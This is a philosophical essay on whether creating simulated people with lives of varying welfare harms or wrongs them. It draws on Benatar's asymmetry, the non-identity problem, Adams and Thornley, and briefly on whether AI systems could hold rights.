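Elizabeth Harman defends such an account, on which an act harms someone if it causes her to be in a bad state, such as pain, illness or injury. The state must be bad in itself, but it need not be worse than the state she would otherwise have been in. Ruth's 100 units of suffering clearly qualify, so on this view starting World A harms her, whatever we say about non-existence.

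McMahan reaches a similar result, though he agrees with Broome that existence is never better or worse for a person than non-existence. He calls the intrinsic goods and evils that come with creating someone "noncomparative" benefits and harms, meaning that they are good or bad for the person but not better or worse for her. His discount on the good in new lives is based on this distinction. He ranks the reason not to create misery just below the reason not to inflict equivalent misery on an existing person, and above the reason to give an existing person an equivalent benefit. He counts a good and an evil as equivalent if it would be rational for a person not to mind whether she had both or neither. If he is right, the creator has about as much reason not to create Ruth as not to inflict 100 units of suffering on a colleague.

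McMahan sets aside cases in which one could create the same individual without the evil. Such cases could matter for simulations, since programmers can edit programs. If the creator could remove an hour of pain from Ruth's life without turning her into somebody else, leaving it in would harm her in the ordinary comparative sense, but the worked case doesn't include that option.

An obvious objection to the non-comparative view of harm is that it makes every birth a harm, since every human life includes some pain and every parent therefore causes a child to be in bad states. On this view, creating World B would also harm each of its inhabitants, since each suffers 2 units.

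A defender could reply that parents cause only the child's existence, and that something else causes each later pain, as bacteria and sugar cause a toothache. But this reply makes it too easy to avoid responsibility for suffering one knew would follow. It is even less convincing for a deterministic simulation, where the creator's choice of program determines that the toothache will occur.

Another reply is that creating someone harms her only if her life is bad as a whole. On this view, creating the inhabitants of World B harms none of them, since each has a lifetime welfare of +8. But the view also implies that creating people with rollercoaster lives, which contain agony but aren't bad as a whole, doesn't harm them, and it seems wrong to say that this agony is no harm at all.

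It is probably better to accept that every birth involves some harm but deny that this is alarming. A vaccination harms a child slightly and protects her from something worse, and nobody concludes that doctors should stop vaccinating. In the same way, the creator of World B harms each inhabitant by 2 units and benefits her by 10. Whether creating her is wrong then depends on whether the benefit can justify the harm. Seana Shiffrin doubts that it can when the person has not consented.

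The non-comparative account has trouble with other cases. If someone secretly drugs a brilliant pianist and leaves her merely competent from then on, this seems to harm her, even though being a competent pianist is not a bad state. The comparative account handles this case easily, since the drug leaves her worse off. A defender of Harman's view can say that causing a bad state is one way of harming someone and making them worse off is another.

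### Feinberg and wrongful life

Courts have faced a practical version of this problem in "wrongful life" cases, in which a child with a severe condition sues a doctor whose negligence kept the parents from avoiding the conception or ending the pregnancy. Damages are supposed to make up the difference between the plaintiff's condition and what it would have been without the negligence. In *Gleitman v. Cosgrove* (1967), the Supreme Court of New Jersey rejected such a claim partly because it could not measure a life with impairments against no life at all.

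Joel Feinberg, a philosopher of law, tried to keep the comparative test while allowing that creating someone can harm them in the worst cases. In a 1986 essay on wrongful life, he argued that some lives are so bad that it would be rational to prefer never having existed. On his account, saying that such a child would have been "better off" expresses this judgement about preference and doesn't describe how things go for a child who doesn't exist. His view resembles the fitting-attitudes analysis, and both face the same opposition. In another passage that Arrhenius and Rabinowicz quote, Allen Buchanan and his co-authors insist that non-existence is "no condition at all". They say this even about Tay-Sachs disease, which usually kills children within a few years.

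Feinberg's test is hard to meet. Most children with impairments have lives worth living, so on his view creating them does not harm them, however hard those lives are. Ruth meets the test easily, because her life has nothing good to offset the suffering. The 950 and the inhabitants of World B fall far short of it. The creator is also a more direct cause than the doctor in a typical wrongful life suit, who neither conceived the child nor gave her the disease.

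### Benatar's asymmetry

David Benatar, a South African philosopher, thinks that creating someone harms her even if her life is very good. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm, and he applies this to all sentient beings. Conscious inhabitants of a simulation would be included. His argument, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* sets out in detail, rests on four claims:

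| | If a person exists | If that person never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Its presence is bad | Its absence is good, even if nobody enjoys that good |
| Pleasure | Its presence is good | Its absence is not bad, unless somebody is deprived of it |

Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing when it comes to pain, because the absence of pain is good and its presence is bad. In his view, the pleasure in a life doesn't make existing better than never existing, because a person who never exists doesn't miss it. Never existing is then better on pain and no worse on pleasure.

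The amounts of pleasure and pain make no difference to this result. If a life contains 1,000 units of bliss and one pinprick, never existing has the advantage of avoiding the pinprick, while the bliss gives existence no advantage, so creating the person harms her. Without the pinprick, existing and never existing would tie. The philosopher Fumitake Yoshizawa notes that Benatar means the asymmetry to cover harms and benefits in general, including frustrated and satisfied desires. A creator therefore couldn't avoid this conclusion by building inhabitants who feel no pain but sometimes fail to get what they want.

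Benatar defends the step about pleasure with an analogy. He imagines two people, Sick, who often falls ill but recovers quickly, and Healthy, who never falls ill but lacks the capacity for quick recovery. That capacity is good for Sick, but it does not make him better off than Healthy, who has no use for it. Benatar thinks pleasure is similarly good for a person who exists, but does not make them better off than someone who never exists. However, quick recovery is valuable only because illness is bad, while pleasure seems to be good in itself, so the analogy works only if we already think of pleasure as a remedy for something.

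His main support for the table is that it explains other widely shared judgements, such as the procreation asymmetry. Having a child for the child's own benefit is also strange, but avoiding having one for the child's sake is not. We can regret for a person's sake that we created her, but never that we failed to create her. And we are sad that people suffer in a distant country, but not that an empty island lacks the happy people who might have lived there.

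### Objections and replies

Thaddeus Metz proposes a symmetrical table, in which absent pain is merely not bad and absent pleasure is merely not good. Benatar replies that his asymmetry is a claim about value, and that he never called such a table illogical. He thinks anyone who gives up the asymmetry loses its explanation of the other judgements.

This reply works only if there is no better explanation, and there seem to be several. David DeGrazia suggests that our duties not to harm are much stronger than our duties to benefit, and that reproductive liberty also matters. McMahan's ranking of reasons would explain why avoiding misery has priority without implying that a pinprick outweighs bliss. The judgement about regret needs little explanation, because if we fail to create someone, there is no one for whose sake we could regret it. Brown (2011), in *Better Never to Have Been Believed*,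 also argues that a better explanation of the main asymmetry allows existence to be harmless in many cases.

Ben Bradley objects that if pleasure is good and its absence is not, then pleasure is better than its absence, and this should count in favor of existence. Benatar has to deny this link between goodness and betterness for pleasure while relying on something like it for pain.

I think Harman's objection is strongest as a question about whom the absence of pain is good for. She argues that Benatar shifts between what is good for a person and what is good impersonally. Ruth's pain is bad for Ruth, but if she never exists, the absence of that pain can be good only impersonally. Benatar answers that we should judge the absence by the interests of the person who would otherwise have existed. But an inhabitant of World B would have an interest in her 10 units of good as well as in avoiding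 her 2 units of suffering. By that standard, losing the good ought to count against non-existence.

Other critics, including Draper (2023) in *Benatar and Beyond*, accept the asymmetry but argue that it doesn't show that it is better never to have existed. In *Do not go gentle*, Andreas Mogensen explains how this could be, arguing that we should not assume that something worse plus something no better must be worse overall.

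A choice between careers illustrates roughly how that can happen. Suppose that being a lawyer is neither better nor worse than being a musician, and that the two aren't exactly equal. Cutting the lawyer's pay by a pound makes that career slightly worse, but not worse than being a musician. If the good in an inhabitant's life makes existing similarly hard to rank against never existing, adding a pinprick need not make existing worse than never existing. Someone who accepts this reply can keep the procreation asymmetry without accepting that creating World B harms anyone overall. The reply doesn't help to defend creating World A's 50 lives, which contain no good that could make the ranking hard.

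Benatar's second argument, which doesn't use the table, is that people overrate their own lives because they remember good experiences more readily than bad ones, adapt to misfortune and compare themselves with others who are no better off. Critics answer that widespread gladness to be alive is some evidence that life is good. The figures in the worked case are correct by assumption, so this argument cannot make +8 negative. But it would be a serious worry for a real creator who arrived at +8 by asking simulated people whether they were happy.

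### Starting a life and continuing it

Benatar opposes starting good lives, but he doesn't think people who have them should die. He sets a higher standard for a life worth starting than for a life worth continuing. For example, people may think it best not to create a child who will lack a limb and still see no reason to end the life of a child who lacks one.

Belshaw (2024), in *Anti-Natalism and the Asymmetry*, asks what justifies using one standard for starting a life and another for a life that has already begun. Figs may be worth eating once they are on the plate but not worth picking, because picking them takes effort and the figs themselves are the same. Belshaw doubts that an hour of toothache at 39 could be a reason not to start an otherwise happy person's life if it is no reason to regret that she was ever born.

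Belshaw is an anti-natalist himself, for a different reason. He thinks later pleasures can compensate a person for pain because she can want a future and accept pain to have it. Babies and most animals can't do this, so every human life starts with pain that isn't compensated. He also thinks the good in a life gives us no reason to start it, so nothing offsets that early pain. He concludes that starting an ordinary human life is wrong and that, considering only the baby's sake, we should end that life before compensation becomes possible.

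Belshaw says there would be no objection to starting the life of someone who came into existence "fully formed", already a person. So a version of World B that begins with a thousand adults could be permissible, while a version in which the same people go through a simulated infancy would be wrong if they felt any uncompensated pain as babies, even a few hours of colic. This makes it hard to believe that his view explains what is wrong with creating people.

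McMahan objects to the claim that good experiences count for nothing unless the individual already wants them. Suppose we could now arrange, without sacrificing anything, for a baby to have more good in her life if she reaches 30. He thinks we have a reason to do it, although the baby has no desires about being 30. He also thinks that a baby's pleasures can offset her pains if they come close together, because the same continuous consciousness has both. On Belshaw's view, a greater pleasure an hour later does nothing to make up for a baby's pain.

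In a reply that Belshaw quotes, Benatar says that an argument should start from firm premises, and that the claim that killing babies never wrongs them is not a firm premise. That is a fair point, but Benatar's own premises lead to the pinprick result, which most people find at least as hard to accept as the premises are easy to accept. Belshaw points out that his own version of the argument doesn't condemn a life whose only pain is an hour's toothache in adulthood.

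Twenty years after Benatar's book, philosophers are still asking whether his view can stay neutral about death. Matti Häyry asked him about Marzipan, the last guinea pig on Earth, whose dying owner could kill her painlessly to spare her a miserable end. Benatar said that euthanasia would be right if Marzipan were already suffering unspeakably, but that the case is harder if she could first live normally for some time. This fits his distinction between starting a life and continuing one, since Marzipan already exists and has some interest in going on. But it also means he gives weight to the good in a life once it has begun, which makes it more puzzling that he gives it none beforehand.

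### What each account implies for the two worlds

| Account | The unfortunate 50 | The fortunate 950 | World B's 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative, with Broome's argument | No harm | No benefit | No benefit |
| Comparative, with Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's reply | Harm | Benefit | Benefit |
| Feinberg's test | Harm | No harm | No harm |
| Non-comparative (Harman, McMahan) | Harm of 100 each | Harm of 5 and benefit of 25 each | Harm of 2 and benefit of 10 each |
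| Benatar's asymmetry | Harm | Harm | Harm |

Only Broome's argument implies that World A doesn't harm the 50, and even that argument doesn't imply that creating them is acceptable. Broome doesn't require a better outcome to be better for somebody, so he can still say that a world with Ruth in it is worse.

The 950 are harder to classify, because it depends on whether we mean harm in some respect or harm overall. On the non-comparative account, all the suffering in their lives counts as harm, and it makes up nearly half of the suffering in World A. If we just added up harms, the creator would be almost as blameworthy for the good part of World A as for the bad part. That seems mistaken, since each of the 950 also receives five times as much good as suffering. We therefore have a reason to consider each inhabitant's life as a whole before adding up harms across people.

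Lives in World B have the same 5 to 1 ratio of good to suffering as the lives of the 950, but less of both. So an objection to World B based on harm should apply at least as strongly to the 950. Benatar would accept that, and would presumably regard the harm to the 50 as much worse than the harm to either group. Someone who thinks it wrong to run World A but fine to run World B needs an account of harm that distinguishes the 50 from the others. Feinberg's test does this, as does the comparative account if we accept Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's reply, and the non-comparative account provided that benefits can outweigh harms within a life.

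### Bad for her, harmful to her, and a wrong to her

People who object to creating Ruth may be making any of three claims. One is that her existence is bad for her. This claim is true of the 50 but false of the other 1,950 inhabitants. The figure of −100 is enough to establish it, without any comparison between her life and non-existence, so McMahan can accept it while denying that existing is worse for her than never existing.

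A stronger claim is that creating Ruth harms her. This claim requires an account of how the creator's act relates to the bad life, and comparative and non-comparative views disagree about that relation. A welfare-focused theorist can mostly avoid the disagreement, because she can count Ruth's life as −100 and treat it as a reason against World A without deciding whether to call it a harm.

Creating Ruth *wrongs* her only if the creator owed it to her not to create her, and the fact that it harms her doesn't guarantee that. A dentist harms a patient a little without wronging him, and a creator with excellent but misleading evidence that every life would be good might harm Ruth without wronging her. The creator in the worked case has no such excuse, since she knows what the table contains. But a rights-focused theorist still has to explain how Ruth could have a claim against the act that brought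 her into existence. If he accepts Broome's argument, he can't base that claim on her being worse off.

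## Rights of people who would not otherwise exist

The claim that the creator wrongs Ruth requires what the philosopher Corey Katz calls a directed duty, one that the creator owes to Ruth in particular. But when the creator is deciding whether to run the program, Ruth does not yet exist to be owed anything, and she never will exist if the creator leaves it off.

### Rights that begin after the act

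Joel Feinberg imagined a man who hides a bomb in a kindergarten closet and sets it to go off in six years. It kills and maims dozens of five-year-olds, none of whom existed when he planted it. He couldn't defend himself by saying that the children had no rights when he set the timer, because they had rights when the bomb exploded and he had every reason to expect children in the room. Magnusson (2018), in *Children’s rights and the non-identity problem*, concludes that the rights people will have later can give us duties now.

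Feinberg's children would have existed whatever the bomber did, whereas Ruth exists only if the creator runs World A. Magnusson calls people in her position "contingent future right-holders". Applied to Ruth, the argument is:

1. If Ruth exists, she has a right that nobody knowingly give her a life not worth living.
2. If the creator runs World A, Ruth will exist, and the creator will knowingly have given her such a life.
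3. So if the creator runs World A, the creator will have violated Ruth's right.

The first premise is conditional, so it doesn't give rights to an imaginary person. The concern is for the actual person who would be suffering if the creator ran the program. The creator doesn't have to pity a merely possible Ruth if the program stays off.

If the program is never run, nobody has an unmet right, not even the people who would have had good lives, since they never exist. A rights theorist can therefore explain both halves of the procreation asymmetry without claiming that a good life has zero value, a claim that caused problems when the asymmetry was treated as a scoring rule. But rights then give the creator no reason to run World B.

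Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, also bases reasons on the standpoints of particular individuals. On his view, the suffering in a life can require us not to create it, while the happiness in a life can only permit us to create it. The 10 units of good in each World B life could therefore make running World B permissible, though not obligatory, despite the 2 units of suffering. Ruth's life contains no happiness that could permit creating it. A defender of World A would have to claim that the happiness of the 950 can permit creating the 50, which Pummer's distinction doesn't establish.

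David Heyd rejects the whole approach because he thinks only identifiable people can have rights. Prospective parents cannot know which sperm will meet which egg. More fundamentally, their choice determines who will exist, so Heyd doesn't see how that person's rights could limit the choice. Magnusson replies that rights depend on what kind of being someone is and her relations to others, not on which individual she is, and that we know what any child will need before we know which child will exist.

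The first of Heyd's worries hardly applies to a deterministic simulation, because a creator with a full forecast of World A could list the 50 by name and the day each will be in most pain. The second worry remains, and Heyd accepts extreme implications of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, he denies that it is wrong to create someone even when her life is not worth living. He places such choices outside ordinary ethics, so he doesn't call them permissible either. On his view, a creator could run a program containing only the 50 without wronging any of them. It is more plausible that he has set the wrong condition for having rights.

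### The right against a life not worth living

The right in the first premise is minimal. All two thousand possible inhabitants would have it if they existed, but only the 50 in World A could complain that the creator had violated it, because the others all have lives worth living. Running World A violates the right 50 times, while running World B or running nothing doesn't violate it at all.

Several philosophers think people are entitled to more than this. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that creating someone without "at least the ordinary chances of a desirable existence" is a crime against that being. Bonnie Steinbock thinks children should have a reasonable promise of the things that make human lives good, such as pleasure, learning and relationships. David Archard sets a still higher standard, that each child should enjoy a significant number of the rights in the United Nations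 Convention on the Rights of the Child. Magnusson proposes that parents must be able to meet a child's basic interests in health, food, shelter, safety from abuse and adequate care.

He argues that because existing children have rights to these things, a child should also have a right to be born into conditions in which somebody can provide them. He adds that if we accept that an act can wrong a person without leaving her worse off, we have no obvious reason to limit such wrongs to creating lives not worth living.

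A higher standard would change the comparison between the two worlds. None of these philosophers states a standard in units of welfare, but if everyone had a right to a life of at least +10, World A would still contain 50 violations, while World B would contain 1,000. Sandberg's equal health policy, which gives everybody the same and perhaps quite poor care, might fail Magnusson's test in the same way.

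The usual objection to high standards is that they are unfair to parents. David Wasserman objects that they would condemn people who are poor or live in unstable places for having any children. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an enslaved couple whose child is sure to be born a slave. It seems harsh to say they act wrongly by having a child. Magnusson answers that we don't weaken children's rights so that more people can count as fit to raise them, and that we should respond to injustice against would-be parents by helping them instead.

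This dispute matters less for simulations, because a creator who can't provide decent lives loses a project rather than the chance of a family. There is a good case for holding creators to the higher standard, but the minimal right is enough to distinguish the two worlds and is much less controversial. Wasserman himself accepts that it is not permissible for people to have a child if they can't give it a life worth living.

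Ingmar Persson raises a different difficulty, that parents also have rights. If procreative liberty includes a right to have a child whose own rights will go unmet, nobody can respect both the parents' right and the child's rights. The conflict is milder in the creator's case. Parents exercise a right over their own bodies, while the creator presumably claims a right to do as she likes with a computer she owns, but ownership doesn't usually include permission to use it to torment people.

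### Limits on action and totals of violations

People who accept that World A would violate 50 rights can still disagree about what follows. A consequentialist who counts rights violations among the bad things in an outcome will try to minimise them. Robert Nozick called this approach a "utilitarianism of rights" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He instead treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuing any goal, including reducing violations.

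In the basic case the two approaches agree, since running World A involves 50 violations and running nothing involves none. They can disagree when other people might also violate rights. Suppose a rival laboratory is about to run a program with 500 lives like Ruth's, and the creator can stop it only by occupying the shared hardware with World A. If her goal is to minimise violations, she should run World A, because 50 is less than 500. If Ruth's right is a constraint, the creator may cut the power or plead with the rival, but she may not create Ruth to prevent a greater number of violations.

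A theory that gives rights violations a finite weight can also permit World A. Suppose each violation subtracts v units of welfare, in addition to the suffering itself. World A then scores 14,000 − 50v, so it is worth running if v is below 280. A creator who sets v at 1,000 will refuse World A, but she will accept a version with the same 50 violations and more than 2,750 fortunate inhabitants. Enough fortunate inhabitants can outweigh any finite weight on violations, just as they can outweigh any finite weight on suffering. A constraint is not weighed against welfare, so it rules out World A whatever the total.

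Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, contrasts rights of this kind with William Godwin's view that everyone has a right to whatever the principle of greatest net benefit would assign to them. If that principle means the greatest total, Ruth would have no complaint on Godwin's view, because the greatest total comes from World A with her in it. Such a right offers little protection, because people lose it whenever the greatest net benefit goes against them.

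Constraints also raise a well-known puzzle. If violations are so bad, it seems odd to forbid one that would prevent ten. Nozick's answer, like Rawls's objection to utilitarianism, appealed to the separateness of persons. But the rival's 500 are also separate people, each with only one life, so it isn't clear that this justifies a constraint when a rival is involved. A defender of constraints has to add that what the creator does to Ruth matters in a way that what the creator fails to prevent does not. Many people believe this, and it is their real disagreement with consequentialists.

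Nozick also left open whether constraints give way when respecting them would lead to catastrophe. Even if they do, the exception doesn't apply in the basic case, because not running World A just leaves a computer empty, which is not a catastrophe.

### Different starting states, different people

Ruth can't say that the creator could have given her one of World B's modestly good lives instead, because nobody in World B would have been Ruth. This is an instance of the non-identity problem, the difficulty of saying who a choice wrongs when the people it affects would never have existed without it.

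Parfit points out that if your parents had conceived a child more than a month earlier or later than they conceived you, that child would have grown from a different egg and sperm and would have been somebody else. If your parents had married other people, you would never have existed. Large policies change who meets whom and when, so after a century or two they change the whole population. Parfit asks how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

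He then describes a community that uses up its resources instead of conserving them. This makes life slightly better for two hundred years and much worse for many centuries afterwards. But the people in those later centuries have lives worth living and would never have existed if the community had conserved, so the policy is not worse for any of them. Parfit thinks there must still be a reason against the policy, but that it is hard to say what the reason is.

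Something similar would generally happen in a simulation whose inhabitants have simulated parents. Suppose the creator changes one number in World A's starting state so that it rains on the first morning. Some people stay indoors, miss a meeting, marry someone else or conceive a child on a different day. After enough generations, the simulation would contain none of the people who would have existed without the change. If the creator writes the first generation directly into the starting state, a small change might leave those people the same, though she couldn't determine from the program file how much she could alter before they became different people. Worlds A and B have no inhabitants in common, so this uncertainty doesn't affect the worked case.

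Numbering the places in both programs from 1 to 1,000 does not show that running World A is worse for anyone. The creator could say that inhabitant 17 has a life at −100 in World A and a life at +8 in World B, but "inhabitant 17" refers to Ruth in one program and to a stranger in the other. Nobody is worse off in World A than she would have been in World B. Parfit answers a version of this argument with a joke about a general who always makes his the winning side, which he may do by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, the life labelled "inhabitant 17" is better in World B because the label refers to a different person, not because anyone's life has improved.

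The problem is hardest when all the lives are good. Imagine a third program, World C, with a thousand other people, each with a life at +80. A creator who runs World B when she could have run World C violates no minimal right, and nobody in World B is worse off for her choice. Yet most people would say that she had a reason to choose World C. Parfit accounts for this with a principle he calls Q, which holds that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. Q is about which outcome is better, not about anybody's rights. It is unclear how Q ranks Worlds A and B, since most of World A's people are better off than World B's but 50 are far worse off.

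Parfit also argues that it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is worse for particular people. He compares two medical programs when there is only enough money for one. In the first, doctors test pregnant women and cure a condition that would leave the child with a handicap. In the second, they test women who are planning to conceive and advise some of them to wait two months, so that a different child is born without the handicap. Each program would reduce the number of handicapped children born by 1,000 a year. Only the first helps children who would exist anyway, but Parfit judges the two equally worthwhile.

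Even if Parfit is right, the complaints of particular people may still matter to ethics. His examples leave the complaint of the 50 standing because they involve no lives like Ruth's. He stipulates that the handicap leaves life well worth living, so cancelling either program would not violate the minimal right. If the condition instead gave children lives like Ruth's, cancelling either program would lead to a thousand such lives a year, and a rights theorist could object to both cancellations for the children's sake. Ruth can still complain that no one should have been given her life, even though she could not have been given a better one.

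### Woodward's airline and Parfit's waiver

Ruth's second complaint doesn't depend on a comparison with World B. But if Broome is right about comparisons with never existing, the complaint must be based on something other than her being worse off.

James Woodward argued in 1986 that an act can violate a person's rights even if it leaves them better off. In his example, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because he is black, and the flight he wanted to take crashes, killing everyone on board. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the airline still wronged him by treating him unfairly and stigmatising him. Hurley and Weinberg (2015) argue more generally that people can't solve the non-identity problem if they think the only relevant reasons are reasons to promote outcomes. Woodward's example illustrates another kind of reason, the reason to treat people fairly.

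Smith's case differs from Ruth's because his right protects him from a certain kind of treatment, whatever its effect on his welfare, while the right against a life not worth living is about welfare. The airline case is closer to Gregory Kavka's "slave child" example, in which a couple sign a contract, for $50,000, to conceive a child and hand it over as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not otherwise exist, but it has a right not to be a slave. A similar problem could arise in World B. Its +8 lives show that the creator respects the minimal right, but if she ran the program in order to own the inhabitants, she could not answer their complaint about that by citing the table.

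Woodward's airline example does show that someone can have a complaint without being worse off, which is the general point Ruth needs. Another objection is that nobody could have fulfilled her right, because the only program that contains her gives her a life at −100, and it seems unfair to blame the creator for failing to do the impossible. Woodward compares this to making a promise that you know you can't keep. Magnusson gives the example of a man who promises to help paint a friend's house, knowing that his heart condition rules out physical work. The man isn't to blame for his condition, but he wrongs his friend by making the promise, which he could easily have avoided.

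Parfit had already replied to rights-based objections by arguing that people can waive rights that their own creation would otherwise violate. If I have a right to privacy and ask you to marry me, you don't violate that right by accepting, because I am glad and waive it with respect to you. Parfit also discusses a middle-aged man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a British politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man wrote that his mother had been 14 when he was born, and that his early years had been hard but his life was now well worth living. If we told him that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could answer that he waives that right. Parfit thinks this undermines the objection to what she did.

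The philosopher David Velleman denies that being glad to be alive waives a birthright, and Magnusson suspects that people's gladness is too unreliable to excuse anyone. Those doubts matter for World B if its inhabitants have a right to something more than a life worth living. They hardly matter for the 50, because Parfit's argument doesn't apply to them. The letter-writer waives his right because he is glad to exist, but Ruth has nothing to be glad about and so has no reason to waive hers. The 950 can't waive it for her, any more than the other patients in a hospital can consent to her operation. Parfit himself says that when we can't assume everyone affected would waive their rights, an appeal to those rights may provide some objection.

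Ruth might say she waives her right anyway. People sometimes give up rights for no good reason, and the creator of a deterministic simulation could look for a starting state in which Ruth does so. Magnusson describes a cult whose members find an unconscious man and brainwash him, knowing that he will thank them afterwards. His gratitude doesn't excuse them, because they produced it by corrupting his judgement. A waiver that the creator selected along with the pain wouldn't excuse the creator either.

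In 1986 Parfit made a further objection, which Magnusson illustrates with a car accident. A surgeon finds you unconscious and trapped, and cuts off your arm to save your life. You had a right not to be cut, but you have no real grievance, since the alternative was worse. Someone who owes her existence to a violation of her rights may be in the same position. But you would have lost your life if the surgeon had done nothing, whereas Ruth loses nothing that was good for her if the creator does nothing. The creator also causes Ruth's situation, like a surgeon who rammed your car in order to operate, while the surgeon in the example didn't trap you.

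### Adams on a creator who wrongs no creature

Robert Adams, a philosopher of religion, asked a related question in "Must God Create the Best?" (1972). Many theologians had assumed that a perfectly good God would have to create the best possible world. Adams replied that God could create a lesser one without wronging anybody, and he described a world that meets three conditions:

1. None of its creatures would exist in the best possible world.
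2. None of its creatures has a life so miserable that it would be better for that creature never to have existed.
3. Every creature is at least as happy as it would have been in any other possible world in which it could have existed.

No creature in such a world could complain that God should have made the best world instead, since it wouldn't have existed in that world. Nor could it complain that its life is worse than never existing, or that God could have made it happier. The creatures God chose not to create have no complaint either, because they don't exist. Adams also denied that the choice would reveal a flaw in God's character. God can love creatures who haven't earned it by being the best available, and Adams considered such grace a virtue.

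The worked case easily meets the first condition. Worlds A and B have no inhabitants in common, so the people in whichever world is worse would not have existed in the better one.

The third condition is harder to apply. If it covers every possible program, both worlds probably fail it, because somebody in World B could presumably have had one fewer headache and still been the same person. That would matter for an all-powerful creator, who could have run the improved version. But the creator in the worked case has only two programs, and each inhabitant appears in only one of them. Given those options, she makes every inhabitant as happy as she can.

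World A breaks the second condition 50 times. The condition compares a life with never existing, so someone who accepts Broome's argument will want to reword it. It works just as well as a requirement that no creature's life contain more bad than good. Ruth's life fails on either wording. World B passes, as would a program containing only the fortunate 950.

Adams's conditions are meant to guarantee that a creator wrongs no creature. Breaking one of them removes the guarantee but doesn't prove that anyone is wronged. The right against a life not worth living explains why the second condition is there, and so why breaking it wrongs someone.

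### Thornley's dilemma

A theorist who judges creation by individual complaints will probably hold that, other things being equal, we may create good lives but don't have to. Philosophers call theories with this result person-affecting views. Elliott Thornley argues that every version faces problems, and he divides the versions by what they imply about non-identity cases. We can restate his dilemma for simulated people using only two possible inhabitants, Ann and Ben, and three programs.

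| | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | +1 | never exists |
| Program 2 | never exists | +100 |
| Program 3 | +10 | +10 |

Suppose first that the creator can run only Program 1 or Program 2. A narrow person-affecting view permits her to run Program 1, because doing so isn't worse for Ann and Ben would never exist. A wide view requires her to run Program 2, because Ben would benefit much more from existing than Ann would.

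Now add Program 3. A defender of the narrow view has three possible verdicts, and each is hard to accept:

- If Program 1 is still permissible, the creator may give Ann a life at +1 when she could have given her +10 and created Ben with a good life too.
- If Program 3 is permissible, she may leave Ben 90 units worse off for the sake of creating Ann, whom she had no duty to create.
- If she must run Program 2, then adding Program 3 has made Program 1 wrong, even though Program 3 is itself wrong to choose and nothing about the first two programs has changed.

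The third verdict is perhaps the easiest to accept, since a new option sometimes changes which of the others are permissible. If I can save one stranger from a fire at great risk to myself, I may save her or stay outside. If I can save two at the same risk, it seems wrong to save only one. But saving both is permissible in that example, and it is much stranger for an option to become wrong because of an alternative that is itself impermissible.

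Wide views avoid this but have trouble when the choice comes in two stages. Suppose the creator decides on Monday whether to create Ann at +1, and on Tuesday whether to create Ben at +100. Neither life is obligatory, so it seems that she may create Ann and then decline to create Ben. But the result is the same as running Program 1 instead of Program 2, which the wide view forbids. If the view permits the sequence, she can avoid the prohibition by splitting the choice into two steps. If it forbids the sequence, creating Ann on Monday can make it obligatory to create Ben on Tuesday, although creating him would otherwise have been optional. A defender could say that we should judge plans as wholes, but then a past decision about Ann would still determine whether the creator must create Ben, even though she owes this to no one in particular.

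All the lives in these cases are good, so the dilemma doesn't support running World A or undermine Ruth's right. It does count against the view that individual complaints can explain the whole ethics of creation. Parfit drew much the same lesson from the non-identity problem. He thought that a moral theory needs one part about rights and another about beneficence, and that rights can't replace beneficence. A rights theorist who agrees can forbid World A for Ruth's sake and admit that the reason to prefer World C to World B isn't based on rights.

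### Sentience, agency and who can hold rights

The table doesn't describe the 50, some of whom might be infants who live for a few weeks in constant pain and never learn to speak. They would have moral status because they suffer, but that alone doesn't establish that they have rights. Someone could think their suffering matters a great deal and still weigh it against other people's happiness. Nozick discussed a position of this kind, "utilitarianism for animals, Kantianism for people", although he doubted that it was adequate even for animals. He suggested that constraints protect people because they can shape their lives according to an overall plan.

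In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) develop a related idea from John Rawls's later work. For Rawls, a person in the political sense is someone with two moral powers, a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity for a conception of the good. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither power requires sentience. An AI system that felt nothing could in principle have both, and would then be a source of valid claims in its own right. They don't think any current system qualifies, or that one will have these powers unless someone designs it to. They also think we would seriously wrong such a system by treating it as merely sentient, because people owe one another more than the management of pleasant and unpleasant feelings.

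This is a plausible account of what we owe to beings who can reason about justice, but it would be badly suited to World A if it also determined who can hold any rights at all. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar don't deny that sentience can matter morally. The lives most likely not to be worth living are often short or too painful to leave much room for planning. If only agents had rights, the creator could make World A permissible by ensuring that the 50 died before they learned to think. Rawls included infants because they have a potential that children ordinarily realise in time, but in a deterministic simulation it may be settled from the start that a particular infant will never realise it.

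Joseph Raz's theory of rights accounts for these infants better. In his view, someone has a right if some aspect of her wellbeing is a sufficient reason to hold others under a duty. An infant's interest in not having a life of unrelieved pain is surely a sufficient reason, whether or not she could ever form a plan, so sentience is enough for the right that matters in World A.

Consciousness may not be necessary for having a complaint. Suppose the creator replaces the 50 with characters who talk, plan and pursue goals but feel nothing. This would be a very large improvement, because it would remove all 5,000 units of suffering in those lives, but it might not remove every complaint. Andreas Mogensen explains why in an interview with 80,000 Hours. According to one influential theory, a life goes well to the extent that its owner's desires are satisfied. If something without consciousness can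 have desires, then we can harm it by frustrating them, and anything we can harm seems to deserve some concern.

Mogensen doesn't accept the argument in this simple form. He thinks the desires that matter for welfare are probably the ones with emotion behind them, since people often choose to sit through meetings they don't want to attend. Whether emotions can occur without consciousness is an open question. He mentions a driver whose steering fails at 60 miles per hour, and who is so intent on stopping the car that she may realise only afterwards how frightened she was. But she is conscious and perhaps didn't feel one emotion, so the example is weak evidence about characters who never feel anything. The unfeeling replacements would have a much more doubtful claim than Ruth does.

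Agency matters more for rights that protect a person's choices than for the right against a life not worth living. The fortunate 950 and the inhabitants of World B presumably have plans and values. They have no complaint about how much good their lives contain, but they had no say in whether to take on the suffering that comes with it.

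## Creation without consent

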